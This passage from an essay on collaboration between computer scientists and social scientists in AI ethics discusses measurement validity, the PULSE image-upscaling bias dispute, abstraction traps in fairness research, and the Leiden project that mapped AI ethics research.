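- the systematised concept, an explicit definition that links the term to things people can observe
- the measurement instruments, such as instructions for the people who label text
- the measurements themselves

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. At the first level, "demeaning" could mean many things. The company might define it for particular groups by listing patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. It would then write instructions for annotators, who would count those patterns in a sample of the chatbot's answers. Disabled people might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which they find demeaning.

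They could make this objection without reading any code, which is the main advantage of the framework. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument, which makes important choices about meaning hard for others to see. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping relied on paid online workers without defining a stereotype precisely, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one. Tests of mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness, since some scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data.

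Other researchers have adopted the earlier list of seven kinds of validity. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies it to a new measure of how much search rankings convey gender stereotypes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) draws on it to question the use of language models as judges. These papers show that the ideas have spread among researchers, but not whether companies use them to decide what to release.

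Wallach and colleagues say that readers with no time, money or desire to talk to social scientists can still use the framework, though consulting them is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. This makes the framework easier to adopt, but it also means that a company can use it without involving anyone trained to notice when it is going wrong.

### Dividing the work between disciplines

Other collaborations include social scientists. *A Unifying Bias-aware Multidisciplinary Framework for Investigating Socio-Technical Issues* (Hasan, Rizvi and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for such a team. The members first agree on what they are studying and on a shared vocabulary. Social scientists then collect and interpret the data, machine-learning researchers look for patterns, and both groups compare the results and check them against other sources. The framework marks the steps where an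 interviewer, a translator or an algorithm could introduce bias, and those where the team can reduce it.

The team tried this in a study of online social housing services in Britain, interviewing 100 people from minority ethnic groups in four places. Social scientists read 21 of the transcripts closely and identified discrimination, digital poverty, weak digital skills and limited English as the main difficulties. A model classified passages as positive or negative, and its classifications matched those of human readers 73% of the time. Hasan and colleagues concluded from the combined analysis that Black African communities were more likely to face these difficulties.

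This conclusion has its own validity problem. Software that groups words into topics rated interviews with Black African participants as the most relevant to social housing, but people may discuss housing often without having trouble with it. The team recognised this limit and added the analysis of positive and negative language, assuming that strongly negative language indicates vulnerability. They found different results in two surveys, one of 878 respondents and one of 4,601. In their own survey, for instance, many Black African respondents belonged to a group with little interest in looking for social housing. The surveys used different questions, so they could not settle the matter, but they were a useful check, and the team decided to conduct more interviews.

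In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, had asked social scientists for a narrower kind of help with alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. One proposal was to have two AI systems debate a question while a person judged which had given the most true and useful information. It would work only if people were good enough judges, and Irving and Askell thought psychologists, economists and other social scientists could help find out whether they were.

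AI systems at the time could not hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters. In one prototype, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the picture, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But in an early debate about theoretical computer science, a judge without expert knowledge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

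This was a service role, because the AI researchers had chosen the problem and wanted help with the human part of it. For example, they asked whether judges could improve with training and whether teams would judge better than individuals. They concentrated on the values of one person rather than a group because even that problem was hard, so a political scientist who wanted to ask whose values should count would have had to work on a different problem. But Irving and Askell admitted that they lacked the experience to specify all the experiments they needed, and invited people from other fields to help.

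When OpenAI announced its paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), it described plans to hire social scientists full time. Some of its researchers had already helped organise a workshop at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences, and they continued to meet the other organisers. Few jobs seem to have followed, and these seem to have suited cognitive scientists with strong quantitative training more than social scientists in general. Language models can now debate in ordinary language, so researchers no longer need people to stand in for the models, but they still need to know how well people judge the debates.

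### Mussgnug's objection

Alexander Mussgnug, a philosopher and former AI practitioner, thinks this kind of borrowing can help sustain the problems it is meant to solve. In *Interdisciplinary research*, Mussgnug (2026) takes Jacobs and Wallach's proposal as a leading example and finds the same pattern in attempts to adapt medical ethics or drug regulation to AI.

The argument is that AI practitioners need to borrow rules that psychologists and education researchers already have for checking their measures, often because earlier researchers made mistakes. People who apply AI to psychology or education can avoid those rules if everyone regards applied AI as a separate field. When harm results, scholars import the missing rules. Practitioners adopt them partly to prevent harm and partly to make their field look legitimate, and they tend to keep the parts they can turn into statistical requirements.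 They then apply the rules without the training, professional standards and institutions that originally supported them.

Mussgnug adds that importing a rule treats applied AI as a separate field that did not already have to follow it. Practitioners may then see the rule as optional, and adopting it makes their field look more respectable. Sociologists call this boundary work because it maintains the line between fields. On this view, scholars who bring in the rules address problems caused by the separation while helping to maintain it.

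Mussgnug's main case is educational AI. In the early 2010s, researchers who applied data analysis to education began to present learning analytics as a discipline distinct from educational science. They often treated a measure of learning as if it were learning itself. Critics urged them to borrow methods of validation from educational science, and more of them now do. But according to Mussgnug, they often limit themselves to statistical tests and pay less attention to what learning means or how it depends on a student's circumstances.

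For example, a company might sell schools a score for "engagement" based on how long pupils spend on their exercises. The company could show that the score is stable and correlates with grades. A teacher might still object that some pupils work slowly because they are thinking, or that children behave differently when they know software is monitoring them. Educational researchers also value pupils' autonomy and teachers' discretion, and showing that the score correlates with grades does not protect either.

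Mussgnug offers three ways forward but does not choose between them. The first is to deny that applied AI is a discipline. An economist who simulates a market on a computer is still doing economics, so someone who uses AI to estimate poverty should meet the standards of the social sciences that study poverty. The second is to accept that applied AI has become a discipline and try to change that. For instance, researchers could publish applied work in the journals of established fields, and those fields could give their experts more technical training. The third is to keep applied AI separate, which has benefits such as sharing lessons between areas of use, but look for better ways to collaborate with other disciplines than using them as a service.

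### Is borrowing harmful or only incomplete?

Mussgnug's evidence shows that borrowing is often incomplete, but not that it leaves people worse off. He accepts that Jacobs and Wallach's proposal would improve on current practice. Learning analytics had also begun to separate from educational science before the calls for validation he cites, from 2015 and 2020. Borrowing therefore did not cause the separation, though it may have prolonged it. Mussgnug does not compare practitioners who borrowed these methods with similar practitioners who did not, which would be needed to show that borrowing did harm by making practitioners less accountable to teachers and pupils.

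The harm Mussgnug describes is still plausible, because a school that receives a page of validity statistics might stop asking whether it needs the software. The risk is greatest when a company borrows only the statistics. Mussgnug acknowledges that he considers only part of what Jacobs and Wallach propose. He leaves aside their analysis of disputes about fairness, which would be hard to reduce to a statistical requirement. This suggests that practitioners should borrow more of the method, and involve people who know how to use it, rather than stop borrowing.

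The health-care correction also fits Mussgnug's first way forward. Obermeyer and colleagues worked in public health, medicine and a business school, and they judged the algorithm by what it did for patients. They improved it with knowledge from health care, the field where it was being used.

But the same case raises doubts about whether established disciplines would hold AI practitioners to account. Predicting costs was common well beyond the technology industry. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar tools, and the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, but this corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients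 with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The examples from education and criminal justice are not much more reassuring. Many US school districts used unreliable scores to make employment decisions about teachers, often without giving teachers a way to appeal. COMPAS's developers drew on several criminological theories but still defined reoffending as a new arrest.

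Mussgnug could reply that these fields failed to apply what they knew. Health researchers had recognised for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. But nobody made the developers take this into account. A discipline can hold practitioners to its standards only if someone can enforce them, as an ethics committee does when it refuses to approve a study. Mussgnug's suggestions about journals, training and university departments would mainly affect academic researchers. A company can sell risk scores to hospitals without publishing in a medical journal, so hospitals or regulators would have to demand evidence that the scores measure need.

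## Why do the disciplines disagree about words such as "bias"?

In June 2020, AI researchers argued on Twitter about why a program for sharpening images had turned a blurry picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Some blamed biased data, while others thought this explanation left out most of what was wrong. The two best-known people in the argument both worked in computing, so a difference of discipline cannot fully explain their disagreement. But computer scientists and social scientists who work together on AI ethics often disagree about "bias" in similar ways.

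### The PULSE dispute

The program, PULSE, came from a team at Duke University. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, explain that a blurry picture contains so little information that many different sharp faces could have produced it. PULSE therefore doesn't recover the original photograph. It searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator, can produce, and looks for one that would shrink to the blurry picture. If I is the blurry picture, G(z) is the face that the generator makes from a list of numbers z, and DS is the operation of shrinking an image, PULSE looks for a z that satisfies

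‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

After a demonstration went online, a Twitter user posted the image it produced of Obama. Other users found that it turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Asian women white features, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, a column critical of the response from Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that StyleGAN had learned from mostly photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

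Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had helped to expose errors in commercial face-analysis products, replied to LeCun that she was "sick of this framing" (Synced, 2020). She said that people could not reduce the harms of AI to bias in datasets, and recommended a tutorial she had just given on the subject.

Other researchers joined in, and The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected their replies. Some pointed out that a learning system can amplify a small imbalance in its data. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that blaming the data excuses an algorithm's designers from examining their own assumptions.

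LeCun answered in a thread of 17 tweets. He wrote that he had meant only that the data were to blame in this case, and he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. He ended by asking for a rational, unemotional discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. Gebru withdrew. Critics accused LeCun of lecturing an expert on her own subject and telling a Black woman to control her emotions, during worldwide protests against racism. His defenders thought he had argued patiently and in good faith.

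LeCun was at least partly right about PULSE. Menon and colleagues added a section to their paper testing several explanations for the bias. They searched different regions of the generator's range and restarted the search from many random points, but neither made a difference. The search found a matching image for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, and they judged that this variation was not the main cause. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, the generator, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black. But they warned that such generators may exaggerate an imbalance in their training data, so their tests do not show that the data alone were responsible.

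### One word with several jobs

LeCun's first tweet was about statistical bias, specifically an unrepresentative sample. Isbell brought up inductive bias, the assumptions a learning system uses to go beyond its examples. Every such system needs some assumptions, because examples alone do not determine what to conclude about a new case. LeCun replied that he had not meant this kind. His list of five causes was about societal bias. Gebru told her tutorial audience that "Fairness is about society as well", and she went beyond the subject of LeCun's list to discuss how people use computer vision to marginalise others.

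The sociologist Zajko observes that people came to the dispute with different implicit understandings of bias. They could therefore contradict one another without disagreeing about any fact. LeCun could be right that the bias came from the data, and Gebru that the data was not its only source.

Even in the statistical sense, a sample is biased only relative to some population, and statistics alone cannot determine which population to use. LeCun's example of Senegal raises this question. A dataset that matched the population of the United States would still consist mostly of white faces. Suppose that 70% of the faces that could have produced a blurry picture are white. A program that always chose the most likely kind of face would return a white one every time, although its data were accurate. A Black user whose picture came out white would have reason to complain, even if a statistician called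 the sample unbiased.

*How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter to readers prompted by the dispute, makes a similar point about lending. It imagines a lender that has unbiased data and aims for profit. The lender's system might learn to charge the most to people who can't borrow elsewhere. Better data would not correct this, because the fault would lie in the aim.

### Prediction and explanation

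Zajko also notes that data scientists and social scientists often try to answer different kinds of question. In a court, a data scientist may want to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, and a sociologist may want to find out why. The same information can be valuable for one purpose and nearly useless for the other. A defendant's ZIP code may predict missed hearings without causing any. The history of how a district lost its bus routes may explain many missed hearings, but a judge cannot use it to predict which defendant will miss the next one.

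These aims lead people to look for bias in different places. Someone who wants to predict arrests will compare the model's predictions with the arrest records, and may see no bias if the two match equally well for every group. Someone who wants to explain arrests will start with the differences between groups in the records, and will think that relying on a model that accurately reproduces those differences takes for granted what most needs explaining.

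A single project can have both aims, as the researchers who corrected the health-care algorithm showed.

### Abstraction and its five traps

Abstraction means leaving out detail. Computer science students learn early to describe a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and to ignore how it works inside and where the inputs came from. Abstraction lets programmers use other people's code without understanding all of it, and use the same method to sort job applicants or borrowers.

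In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads fairness researchers. They see fairness as a property of a whole court or workplace, of which a model is only one part. They do fairness research themselves, and draw on STS to describe five traps it can fall into.

| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people and institutions around the model | A tool comes with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level. Judges follow its advice only some of the time, so the guarantee may not hold for their decisions. |
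| Portability | Differences between settings | A court adopts a method that suited hiring, where the assumptions behind it were true. |
| Formalism | Parts of a social concept that mathematics cannot capture | Firing someone because of their race is illegal. Firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. |
| Ripple effect | Changes that the technology causes in its surroundings | Judges who see risk scores at sentencing may think more about danger and less about rehabilitation. |
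| Solutionism | The possibility that the best solution is not technical | A court could release people charged with non-violent offences, and would then need no risk scores for them. |

"Solutionism" has a narrower meaning here than in Schmidt's work, because it concerns only technical solutions.

The portability trap is the clearest example of one discipline valuing what another considers a fault. Programmers regard reusable code as more useful, more skilful and even more beautiful than code that works in only one place. Some fairness researchers have therefore designed a "wrapper" that fits around any model that sorts people into categories, making the model's results satisfy a chosen criterion. STS scholars have learned to distrust such portable designs. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed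 for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because its designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

What counts as fair also depends on the setting. An employer who wrongly rejects an applicant at the first stage ends that person's chances, but wrongly letting someone through wastes only a little time at the interview. In a criminal court, a false positive may matter most, because it keeps someone locked up. A designer who labelled a piece of code "fair" would encourage people to move it from one setting to the other without asking which mistakes matter there.

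Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness depends partly on procedure and context, and that people in a democracy can contest what it means and change their minds. They regard these features as essential to the concept, so their objection to formalism goes beyond the simplicity of existing formulas. A formula would leave these features out even if every computer scientist agreed on it.

Selbst and colleagues call abstraction essential to computer science, and accept that modelling everyone who affects a court would lose its benefits. They suggest adding at least one social element to the technical ones, such as the judge's response to a score. They also advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. Sociologists abstract too. The term "structural inequality" leaves out almost everything about the individuals it affects, and a sociologist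 who uses it has judged that those details can safely be left out. Computer scientists and sociologists disagree about which details a study of fairness can omit.

### What counts as good work

Researchers in each field also learn what a good result looks like. Menon and colleagues asked 40 people to rate the quality of images from 1 to 5. PULSE's images scored 3.60 on average, compared with 2.92 for the next-best method and 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs. By the field's usual standard, this was an excellent result.

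But the raters judged whether the images looked good, not whether a face resembled the person in the original photograph. PULSE's designers had defined a correct answer as a realistic face that matches the blurry picture when shrunk, so a white face could be a correct answer to a blurry picture of Obama. They had a sound technical reason for this definition, since many faces fit the same blurry picture. Their critics judged the program by what it did to people who used it, which the published scores did not measure.

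Collaborators may not notice that they have different standards until their work stalls. Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025), in *Making problems*, cite a project in which computer scientists and humanities scholars repeatedly got stuck. The two groups made progress once they had explained to one another how they worked, including what they meant by a research question and by "quality".

### Unequal standing

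People argue differently over a word when one side has more power to decide what it means. Allegra Lab's *Dialogues on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on an online workshop for social scientists, notes that anthropologists and sociologists are scarcer in government and industry than engineers, statisticians and computer scientists. When anthropologists and sociologists join discussions of AI, they find people using "alien versions" of concepts fundamental to their own disciplines, such as "the social", "ethics" and "trust".

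Selbst and colleagues use a theory from the sociology of technology to explain how one meaning of a word can prevail over others. When a technology is new, different groups have different ideas of the problem it should solve. Debate ends when the relevant groups regard the problem as solved, and powerful groups often have the most influence over when that happens. One way to end a debate is to redefine the problem to fit an existing solution. If researchers agree that fairness can be defined mathematically, they may regard a system that satisfies the definition as fair, whatever happens to the people it judges, who usually have little say in the matter.

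Standing also helps explain why the PULSE dispute became so bitter. LeCun's defenders thought he was simply discussing a technical question. Gebru had heard that question many times, and replied that many scholars had already tried to explain the answer. One was the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Earlier that year, she had told an AI conference whose president was LeCun that "computational depth without historic or sociological depth is superficial learning". The statistician Kareem Carr suggested that people turn to technical details because they are more comfortable discussing them than racism.

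None of this settles what caused PULSE's errors, and the tests partly supported LeCun. But if an expert has to explain the basics of her field again each time a more powerful colleague joins the discussion, she has less time to say anything new and may reasonably decide to stop.

### Atomists and holists

*Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2023) traces such disagreements to two outlooks among data scientists. Atomists think facts and values are separate and should stay that way. They see themselves as puzzle solvers whose job is to make progress on problems their field recognises, while policymakers decide how to use the results. Holists think facts and values are inseparable. They see themselves as stewards who have a duty to the people their work affects, because they understand the technology better than politicians or the public.

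Greene and colleagues associate atomism with engineering, computer science and economics, and holism with the humanities, law and qualitative social science. But they find that the outlooks largely cut across disciplines, which fits the PULSE dispute. They class one of themselves as mostly atomist, one as mostly holist and the third as in between.

The difference in outlook led to a dispute over ethics statements. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and had ethics experts review papers that technical reviewers had flagged. Atomists worry that reviewers may misunderstand what they are judging. They might, for example, reject a paper on how to explain a language model's behaviour because the model is unfair, even though the method exposed the unfairness. Atomists also fear that early restrictions will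 stop useful ideas from developing. Fruit, a chess program released in 2004, was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers built on its ideas until their programs were almost unbeatable. Atomists also cite the Soviet Union, where official philosophy distorted science, as a warning against letting values govern research.

Holists are better at noticing values already present in a system. Someone decided to use cost as a measure of need in the health-care algorithm, and to count a realistic face as a correct one in PULSE. Neither looked like a moral decision at the time. Holists also pay attention to people who bear a system's risks without having agreed to them. They have less to say about who should decide when stewards disagree, and the atomists' fear of dogma is most justified there.

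For dialogue, Greene and colleagues adapt an exercise from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. One person states a worry, and the other repeats it as accurately as possible until the first is satisfied. The second then tries to see the matter from the first person's point of view before replying, and the two swap roles. Greene and colleagues add four proposals for particular groups:

- moral education for data scientists, including the arguments against separating facts from values
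- incentives for economists and other atomists, such as prizes for good impact statements
- training in philosophy and law for technology activists, whom they also urge not to threaten opponents with "cancellation"
- technical training for humanities scholars who review AI papers, perhaps through an internship that leads to accreditation

The exercise might have helped LeCun and Gebru discover sooner that he agreed with her point that harms come from more than datasets, because he would first have had to repeat it. But it would also have required Gebru to explain herself again, and having to do so was part of her complaint. Greene and colleagues concede that some of their proposals may not work on social media, where the fiercest arguments take place, and that addressing corporate behaviour probably requires changes in law and governance. They have not tested the proposals, and they base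 their account of the two outlooks on philosophy and history rather than a survey of data scientists.

The proposal for humanities scholars also leans towards atomism. Greene and colleagues want critics to distinguish a technology's features from how organisations use it, which an atomist will find obvious. Selbst and colleagues would reply that a risk score can't be judged fair or unfair apart from the court that uses it, so a reviewer who accepted the distinction would already have conceded much of the argument to the atomists.

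### Should a team agree on its terms first?

Many people think that collaborators should agree on what their words mean before they begin. Tim Gardam, then chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, the charity that funded the Ada Lovelace Institute, made this case to the British Computer Society. In *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, Gardam (2019) called some clarity of definition "the precondition" for gathering better evidence. He argued that people with conflicting interests use words such as "bias", "consent" and "privacy" in their own ways and "simply talk past each other".

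Gardam was presenting the thesis of *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* (2019), a Nuffield Foundation research roadmap by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge. The roadmap drew on academic and policy literature, media coverage and a series of workshops, and found widespread agreement that bias is a core issue and fairness a core value. The PULSE dispute a year later showed that people can agree that bias matters while meaning different things by it, which is a good reason to ask them to define it.

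There are other good reasons to define words such as "bias". Nobody can tell whether bias has fallen without knowing what to count. A company can exploit a vague word by announcing that it has reduced bias and choosing afterwards which kind it meant. Gardam thought definitions would help people separate questions with a technical answer from those that involve competing values, such as how much privacy to give up for a public benefit.

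Moats and colleagues reply that defining terms early favours disciplines that reason from first principles over those that learn from observation. A philosopher or a computer scientist can define fairness before a project starts, but an ethnographer would first need to spend, say, six months in a courthouse finding out what defendants regard as fair. If the team has already fixed its definition, her findings may come too late to change it. Moats and colleagues also think that a disagreement over words can lead a team to see its problem differently. Participants in their focus groups disagreed about whether to define terms at the start.

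Part of Gardam's case still holds despite this reply. He hoped that clearer definitions would at least show people what they disagreed about, and for that they only need to say what they mean by a word; they don't have to agree on one meaning. LeCun could have said that by "bias" he meant the share of white faces in the training data, and Gebru that she meant harm to marginalised people. They would still have had to argue about how much of society a computer scientist should take into account, but they could have skipped the argument about whether data are the only cause, since neither thought so.

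How soon a team needs a shared definition also depends on its task. Auditors checking whether a risk score has become less biased should decide what to measure before they look at the results, or the vendor can point to whichever measure has improved. A team that is still deciding whether a court needs a risk score can start with a provisional definition and change it after the ethnographer has observed the court.

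## What happened when teams tried to work through their disagreements?

Several researchers have written about their attempts to bring together people who build data-driven systems and people who criticise them. The arguments in these projects often changed the questions people asked, but there is less evidence that they changed the systems people built.

### Agre's critical technical practice

Philip Agre thought that the person who builds an AI system should also be its critic. When he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, many AI researchers assumed that people act by forming a plan and then carrying it out. Agre read widely in the humanities and social sciences, and came to think that people mostly respond to the situation in front of them. In 1987 he and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that applied this idea to playing an arcade game about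 a penguin pursued by bees. Pengi chose each move based on what was happening around the penguin instead of planning a route.

Agre called this approach critical technical practice in a 1997 essay on his attempts to reform AI. *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (Blackwell, 2025) explains that he was troubled by how AI researchers named the parts of their programs. A programmer can call a function "reason" or "learn", but the computer runs it the same way under any name. Researchers could then publish papers about a program that reasoned, with little more than a label to support the claim. Someone could just as easily call a function "fairness". Agre wanted people who built AI to know more philosophy and social theory, but he also thought philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they were building it.

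Blackwell, a professor of interdisciplinary design at Cambridge, spent 12 years as an engineer before becoming an academic. His employers' AI products struggled mainly because the engineers didn't understand their customers, so he took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience. From this experience he concludes that the deepest divide is between people who make things and people who criticise them, rather than between the sciences and the humanities. Hiring a philosopher who only commented on finished systems would not bridge that divide.

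Blackwell doubts that many people can both build AI and critique it, because the field moves so fast. Builders and critics could collaborate instead, but he warns that collaboration can be unreflective, or even exploitative, when one discipline merely serves another. Researchers who study how people use computers have widely adopted Agre's idea, though Blackwell concedes that he and Agre may not have reformed AI research. Both men were describing their own careers, so their accounts show that one person can do both jobs, but not how often this works.

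### Critics who watched data scientists at work

Critics who do not build systems can still study how other people build them. In *Critique and Contribute*, Neff, Tanweer and colleagues (2017) compared four common criticisms of data science with what they had seen data scientists do. Two of the researchers had studied data science in US universities for more than two years while working for a large university programme, producing 100 interviews and about 2,450 pages of notes. The other two belonged to a team that spent more than 313 hours watching engineers predict the energy use of planned buildings.

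Critics hold that all data involve interpretation. One group of researchers encountered this when they used a transit agency's payment card records to study whether different communities got equal service. The agency had designed the card system to take payments, so the records omitted everyone who paid cash. The researchers realised that people with low incomes might be more likely to pay cash, so part of their job became working out who was missing from the records.

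Another criticism is that data lose meaning outside the context in which people collected them. Rachel, an oceanographer, combined measurements from dozens of expeditions and found a sudden jump that nothing in the dataset explained. She tracked down a researcher from the relevant cruise and learned that someone had adjusted an instrument's sensitivity. She then worked with the people in charge of the instruments to record future changes automatically.

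Critics also argue that data depend on the people and tools that produce them. Engineers who modelled a new hospital had to guess how much its owners cared about saving energy. The owners had chosen an ambitious target but also seemed to want low building costs. The design team spent much of its time looking for hints about the owners' priorities, because these affected the model's assumptions.

The last of the four criticisms is that people use data to negotiate values. A team building a route-finder for wheelchair users wanted to use OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The map recorded pavements only as features of streets, and the team set out to change this standard. Some volunteers feared that separating pavements from named streets would make it harder to give directions, and the team realised that it had not considered people with impaired vision. The team had to decide whose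 needs the map should represent.

The critics' points were already practical problems for these data scientists, so a lecture on the subjectivity of data would have taught them little. But they found it useful to have a social scientist present. The energy engineers, for instance, discussed conflicts and strategies with the ethnographer who sat in on their meetings.

But the teams mostly questioned their data, and none of the four stories ends with a team deciding that its project was the wrong one. Neff and colleagues also warn that organisations can act unethically even when the people in them are ethical. The teams they studied had a lot of freedom, and much of the work was far from commercial pressure. The researchers picked the four stories from thousands of pages of notes, and they acknowledge that the wheelchair team may have been more thoughtful than most.

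### Asking data scientists to analyse their critics

In *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*, Moats and Seaver (2019) asked data scientists to use the tools of their own trade to analyse a collection of critical social science about data science. These tools included co-word analysis, which finds words that often appear together, and topic modelling, which sorts texts by groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Moats and Seaver wanted people to discuss both what the critics had written and what people could miss by relying on such tools. For example, a data scientist might find that critics often use "bias" and "power" together, but would still have to read the papers to judge whether the critics were right.

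Data scientists' and qualitative social scientists' responses to the exercise revealed conflicting ideas about how the two fields should relate. Moats and Seaver think such unexamined ideas are part of why criticism so rarely affects data science practice. The experiment was a small pilot, and it did not narrow the divide between the fields.

A later discussion suggests why data scientists might find such an exercise frustrating. In 2022 the Data Ethics Club, a reading group with many members at the University of Bristol, discussed the experiment. Day's summary, also titled *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*, reports that the group saw no way for the participants to succeed. Some members would have preferred the data scientists to read the papers and discuss them. Others thought that starting a conversation was a worthwhile result. The group also observed that social scientists like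 to leave questions open to provoke debate, while data scientists try to answer them.

Moats had already tried giving people from different disciplines a shared task. *Interventions with Data* (Moats, 2018) describes three workshops, each lasting three days, held at Linköping University in Sweden in 2017. They resembled hackathons, where programmers and other experts build something quickly, but Moats allowed extra time for defining the problem so that participants would not swap it for one that was easier to solve by computer.

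At the first workshop, one group traced what political campaigns in Britain and the United States had paid to technology companies and other suppliers. "Facebook" appeared in the records under 23 spellings, and the group spent most of a day deciding which names referred to the same organisation. The resulting diagram had two striking clusters. Then a participant tried other settings in the software, which arranged the same network differently, and the finding looked less certain.

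Moats later concluded from such workshops that people often avoided conflict by dividing the work by discipline, and that more interesting ideas emerged when something disrupted this routine. He and several colleagues in Leiden therefore decided to disrupt it deliberately.

### Mapping AI ethics in Leiden

Moats and colleagues borrowed their main idea from the philosopher Patrice Maniglier, who argues that researchers partly create problems by how they describe them, and that new problems come from comparing how two disciplines see something. In the court example, a team that compared the question of who will miss a hearing with the question of why people do might arrive at a third, such as which causes the court could remove. On Maniglier's view, the disciplines have to stay different so that there is something to compare. Universities and funders, by contrast, often want to organise research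 around shared problems instead of disciplines, as if the problems existed independently of how researchers describe them.

The project began in spring 2020, when Moats, who works in STS and digital sociology, received a small grant to visit Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck at Leiden University. Waltman and van Eck specialise in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, often using publication data. Tjitske Holtrop, an anthropologist, soon joined them. Francien Dechesne, a philosopher of technology, and Judit Varga, an STS scholar, joined later. They wanted to map AI ethics as a research field rather than build an AI system. Most of them worked on it part-time, without deadlines.

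They also swapped roles, with the qualitative researchers helping to design searches and the computer scientists helping to analyse texts and interviews. At the end, each member listed the moments when the project had changed direction. They largely agreed on the moments, and describe four of them, but each remembered different aspects as important.

The team first reconsidered the word "interdisciplinarity". Moats had suggested that problems with AI might stem from unequal collaborations, and that publication data could reveal who took part. His colleagues pointed out that AI ethics need not involve collaboration at all. A computer scientist might think alone about ethics, and a sociologist might criticise AI without speaking to anyone who builds it. Moats realised that he had been thinking only of people working together directly, which is what STS researchers usually observe. The team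 left the definition open and asked what forms interdisciplinarity took in the field. Through the argument, they also realised that they were all more committed to the field they were studying than to any particular theory.

They then disagreed about which papers belonged to the field. Their searches covered publications from 2000 to 2019, and the number of papers they found depended heavily on the method.

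| Search method | Papers found | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" and a word beginning with "ethic" in the title or abstract | 1,287 | This seemed far too few for such a fashionable subject. |
| A cluster of papers linked by citations | 1,743 | Moats found citations across disciplines and broad statements of principle, but not other kinds of interaction, such as direct collaboration. |
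| Papers with a high enough score for words about both AI and ethics | 5,455 | Some members thought the choice of words and scores was arbitrary. |

For the largest search, the team gave each search term a score from 1 to 5. A paper qualified if its title and abstract scored at least 5 for AI and at least 5 for ethics. "Machine learning" was worth 4 points and "algorithm" 3, while "fair" was worth 4 and "bias" 2. A paper with all four terms in its title and abstract would qualify, with 7 points for AI and 6 for ethics, even if it never used the word "ethics".

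The larger collection was not necessarily better. Many of its papers hardly discussed ethics, and often used the word only for the committees that approve research on human subjects. But it included more work on specific uses of AI. The team also learned that each search favoured some people over others. Looking for "AI ethics" by name, for instance, might favour researchers who were good at promoting themselves. The members never agreed on the ideal search, so they chose one they could all work with.

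The next disagreement began in a video meeting, when Moats said he could not make a map of the papers that "works". Waltman asked what he meant. At a later meeting, Moats explained that he was hoping for distinct clusters, which might show tensions between approaches to AI ethics. Waltman joked that Moats seemed to be looking for controversy. Holtrop asked whether that meant Waltman was looking for harmony.

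This made Moats notice that he had expected academic papers to show the same kind of conflict as the social media debates he had learned to map. He also used maps to find material worth reading closely, while Waltman and van Eck used them to discover overall patterns. Holtrop couldn't tell the different kinds of map apart by eye and would not normally have attended a technical meeting, but her awkward question helped bring out the difference.

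The team decided to use maps to start discussions among AI ethics researchers instead of treating the maps as the truth about the field. Van Eck then drew a more readable map of the 1,000 most relevant papers, linking those that cited each other or had citations in common. It showed fairly clear divisions between disciplines, which Moats's maps had not.

Finally, the team showed its maps to two online focus groups of five to seven people, one on criminal justice and one on radiology. The results were disappointing at first because participants spent much of the time complaining about what the maps left out, such as research on sustainability. When team members listened to the recordings again, they realised that these complaints were also about whose work counts as AI ethics.

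The discussion of search terms led to an argument about definitions. One participant recalled a social scientist who had refused to define certain words, so that everyone could feel a connection to them. This participant thought the refusal ended discussion. Another participant, a social scientist, found the story annoying and replied that working out where a word is unclear is part of the process. Moats and colleagues take the exchange as a sign that disciplines differ even over how to handle different meanings. But it involved only two people, so it is weak evidence of how common either view is.

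Dechesne took part in one of the focus groups before she joined the team, and thought the maps prompted a fairly productive discussion. In workshops she had run earlier, people from different disciplines read articles together and quickly got stuck. Her experience is a reason to doubt that Moats and Seaver's experiment would have gone better if the data scientists had read the papers.

### What the Leiden project can show

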